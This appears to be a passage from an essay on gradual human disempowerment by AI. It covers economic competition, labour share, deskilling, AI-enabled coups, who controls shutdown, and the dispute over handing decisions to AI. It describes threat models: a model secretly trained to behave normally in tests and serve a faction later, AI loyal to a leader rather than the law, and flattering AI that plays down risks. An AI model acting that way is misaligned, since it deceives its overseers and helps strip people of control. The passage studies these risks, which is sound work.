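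Competition could start the process. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives Ball's own views, describes a hypothetical company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people can, even when AI helps them. If human involvement only slows the business down, the owners have a powerful incentive to let the AI run it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an earlier stage, in which people working with AI assistants compete against people working alone. If those with assistants win because they are faster, but their output reflects human values less faithfully, important work will start to drift from what people want while people are still doing some of it.

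### Ownership, votes and honest advisers

The most thorough critique is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI took over all paid work, the income would still go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems somehow earned their own wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Davidson accepts that a few people would end up with most of the wealth, but considers that a different problem from humanity losing control.

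One answer is that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. People without wages depend on that enforcement more than workers do, because they cannot earn a living if they lose their savings or benefits. Davidson's distinction also offers an elected government little reassurance, since a legislature that takes its instructions from a few dozen owners of AI companies has lost control of AI even though people are still in charge.

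*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through companies owned by people. It relies on politics for protection, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They probably will, but a power can survive as a formality. Every act of the British Parliament still needs the monarch's assent, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. British monarchs did not lose their power quietly, though. Parliament fought and executed one king, and later replaced another. Voters might also fight if they saw that they were losing power.

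Davidson also expects help from aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend. Leaders would have honest AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and citizens could have AI that represented their political interests. How well this works depends on whom each AI serves. An AI loyal to a ministry might protect it from its own minister. An AI loyal to the president personally would make a dictatorship easier. Citizens' assistants would help, but a large company could buy far more computing power than citizens could in any dispute.

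Davidson doubts that competition would leave everyone without a choice, since only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. But he sketches a version of the argument that he found more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading developers are spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms sell products built on their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so honest products lose sales. Davidson guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

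Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit's include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects conflict and sudden reversals rather than a slide, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. American politics in 2026 lends this some support. AI influenced many votes in November, and Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have since formed a caucus to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. But opponents of AI can also lose, so Jedlička's argument implies that the outcome is harder to predict but doesn't show that it will be safe.

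### The Collingridge dilemma

Davidson's remaining objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. The dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is a good reason to doubt this. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

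Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. By the time researchers measured its effects on children decades later, refineries and engines depended on it, and the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Ignorance only partly explains the delay, because doctors had warned about lead in the 1920s and the industry dismissed them.

The US government faced both sides of the dilemma in 2026. It forced Fable 5 offline three days after launch, while experts still disagreed about the danger. The Pentagon had used Claude for much longer and took 220 days to remove it, though it did not treat the removal as an emergency.

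To keep control possible, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people can detect early and correct easily. A legislature could apply this to AI by making permission for each important government use expire after two years unless officials demonstrate that they could still manage without it.

### What current figures can and cannot show

If AI is reducing the economy's need for human work, workers' share of national income should fall. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year with that share below half since records began in 1929.

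This fits the argument, but it cannot show that AI is the cause. The share had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT existed, and profits can grow faster than wages for many other reasons. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. If national income grows by 4% while the share falls from 50% to 49.6%, total pay rises by about 3.2%. The 49.6% figure isn't comparable with the historical figure of around 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use, because measures near 60% usually include part of what self-employed people earn.

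Tax revenue is a better guide to how much a government needs its workers. According to the Congressional Budget Office, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, and corporate income tax about 11%. The federal government is therefore far from being funded mainly by taxes on data centres. The 84% overstates the share that comes from work, however, because it includes some tax on investment gains.

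Evidence on the pace of replacement is mixed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. That is very fast, but Anthropic makes Claude and is an unusually keen user of it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that rejects the idea of AI as a separate species, predicts that economic change will take decades and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. Change in software development no longer looks likely to take decades, though it still might in hospitals, courts and ministries.

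Governments have also begun to use AI to draft laws and regulations. The Associated Press reported that in 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and that the councillor who proposed it then revealed ChatGPT had written it. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A council or department can still reject a draft written by AI, so neither case shows that AI made the decision.

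The time people have to check the work matters more than who drafts it. An official who decides 20 benefit claims in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. If AI prepares the decisions and she signs 400 a day, she has 72 seconds for each. A count of government AI uses would not show this difference, and neither would the records, which would name a human decision-maker in both cases.

Officials can take such work back only if they still know how to do it. Some of the best evidence that skills fade comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics started using it to spot growths in the bowel. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop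 of about a fifth. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for. The study covered only a few months, and it cannot show whether tax inspectors or lawyers would lose their skills in the same way.

### A seizure of power with the off switch in hand

A small group could also use AI to take power suddenly or keep it illegally. Coups have always needed many helpers, who can refuse to take part. Robots that followed every order would remove that check. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 members had got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out and that he had not obeyed.

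*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three dangers. Leaders might deploy AI loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone at a developer might secretly train a model to behave normally in tests and serve them later. Or one group might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The people in a position to attempt a coup include heads of government, generals and executives of AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses the risk of AI companies seizing power in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

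No known coup has depended on AI in this way. But gradually replacing people with AI makes a coup easier, because a government that replaces soldiers and clerks to save money also loses the people who might have disobeyed an illegal order.

The group would probably control the off switch as well. A shutdown order normally goes to whoever runs the system, so a court or legislature would be sending it to the people seizing power. The group could also use a lawful shutdown power against everyone else, switching off the AI that journalists, opposition parties and judges rely on while keeping its own.

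It is hard to decide who can safely be given the power to switch off military AI. Anthropic cannot shut down a Claude model once it is running on military systems, as the California court found. The company therefore cannot disable the military's tools in the middle of a war, but it also could not shut the model down if a defence secretary used it against Congress. A legislature could give a separate agency its own technical means of stopping military AI on a court's order, but that agency would then be a target for foreign hackers and anyone planning a coup.

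### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People might also give up control on purpose. Davidson argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so if AI were truly aligned, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Others make a similar argument about self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers.

On 25 November 2026 Mills reported, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees similarly think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not establish how many employees hold this view, which is not company policy. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei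 has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day in a post quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the fuller text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei notes that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better decisions than democracy. He argues that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and that the same applies to government by AI.

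He thinks letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, could save many lives. But he would consider limiting AI that builds its own successors and slowing some uses to give workers time to adapt. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

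Most of Amodei's earlier remarks fit this distinction. In a February interview with The New York Times, he favoured leaving decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake, which can be read as a point about tasks. He has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. One idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to fit in. It is a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. He didn't endorse it as a plan, but deciding who gets a society's resources is a large part of governing.

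Two rivals had commented before him without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control was "a terrible sales pitch". Both men's companies compete with Anthropic for customers, and neither man committed his company in these statements to a limit on what its AI may decide.

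Mowshowitz thinks no leading developer has a workable alternative to a handover, and the only plan he knows of that is better than a handover is not to build superintelligence. He credits Boaz Barak with a serious attempt at an alternative, which would use AI to monitor other AI so that people stay in charge. It would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know how to set one. Ball calls the expectation that AI will take over running society a "silent consensus". In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

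Amodei's line between tasks and government will be hard to draw inside a ministry, because an AI that decides asylum claims is both doing a task and exercising state power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. By that standard, a parliament could let AI decide asylum claims and remain in control, as long as officials can overturn its decisions and enough trained staff remain to take over the caseload. If the staff have gone, parliament can still repeal the law that lets AI decide, but claims will pile up until it hires and trains new people or switches the system back on.
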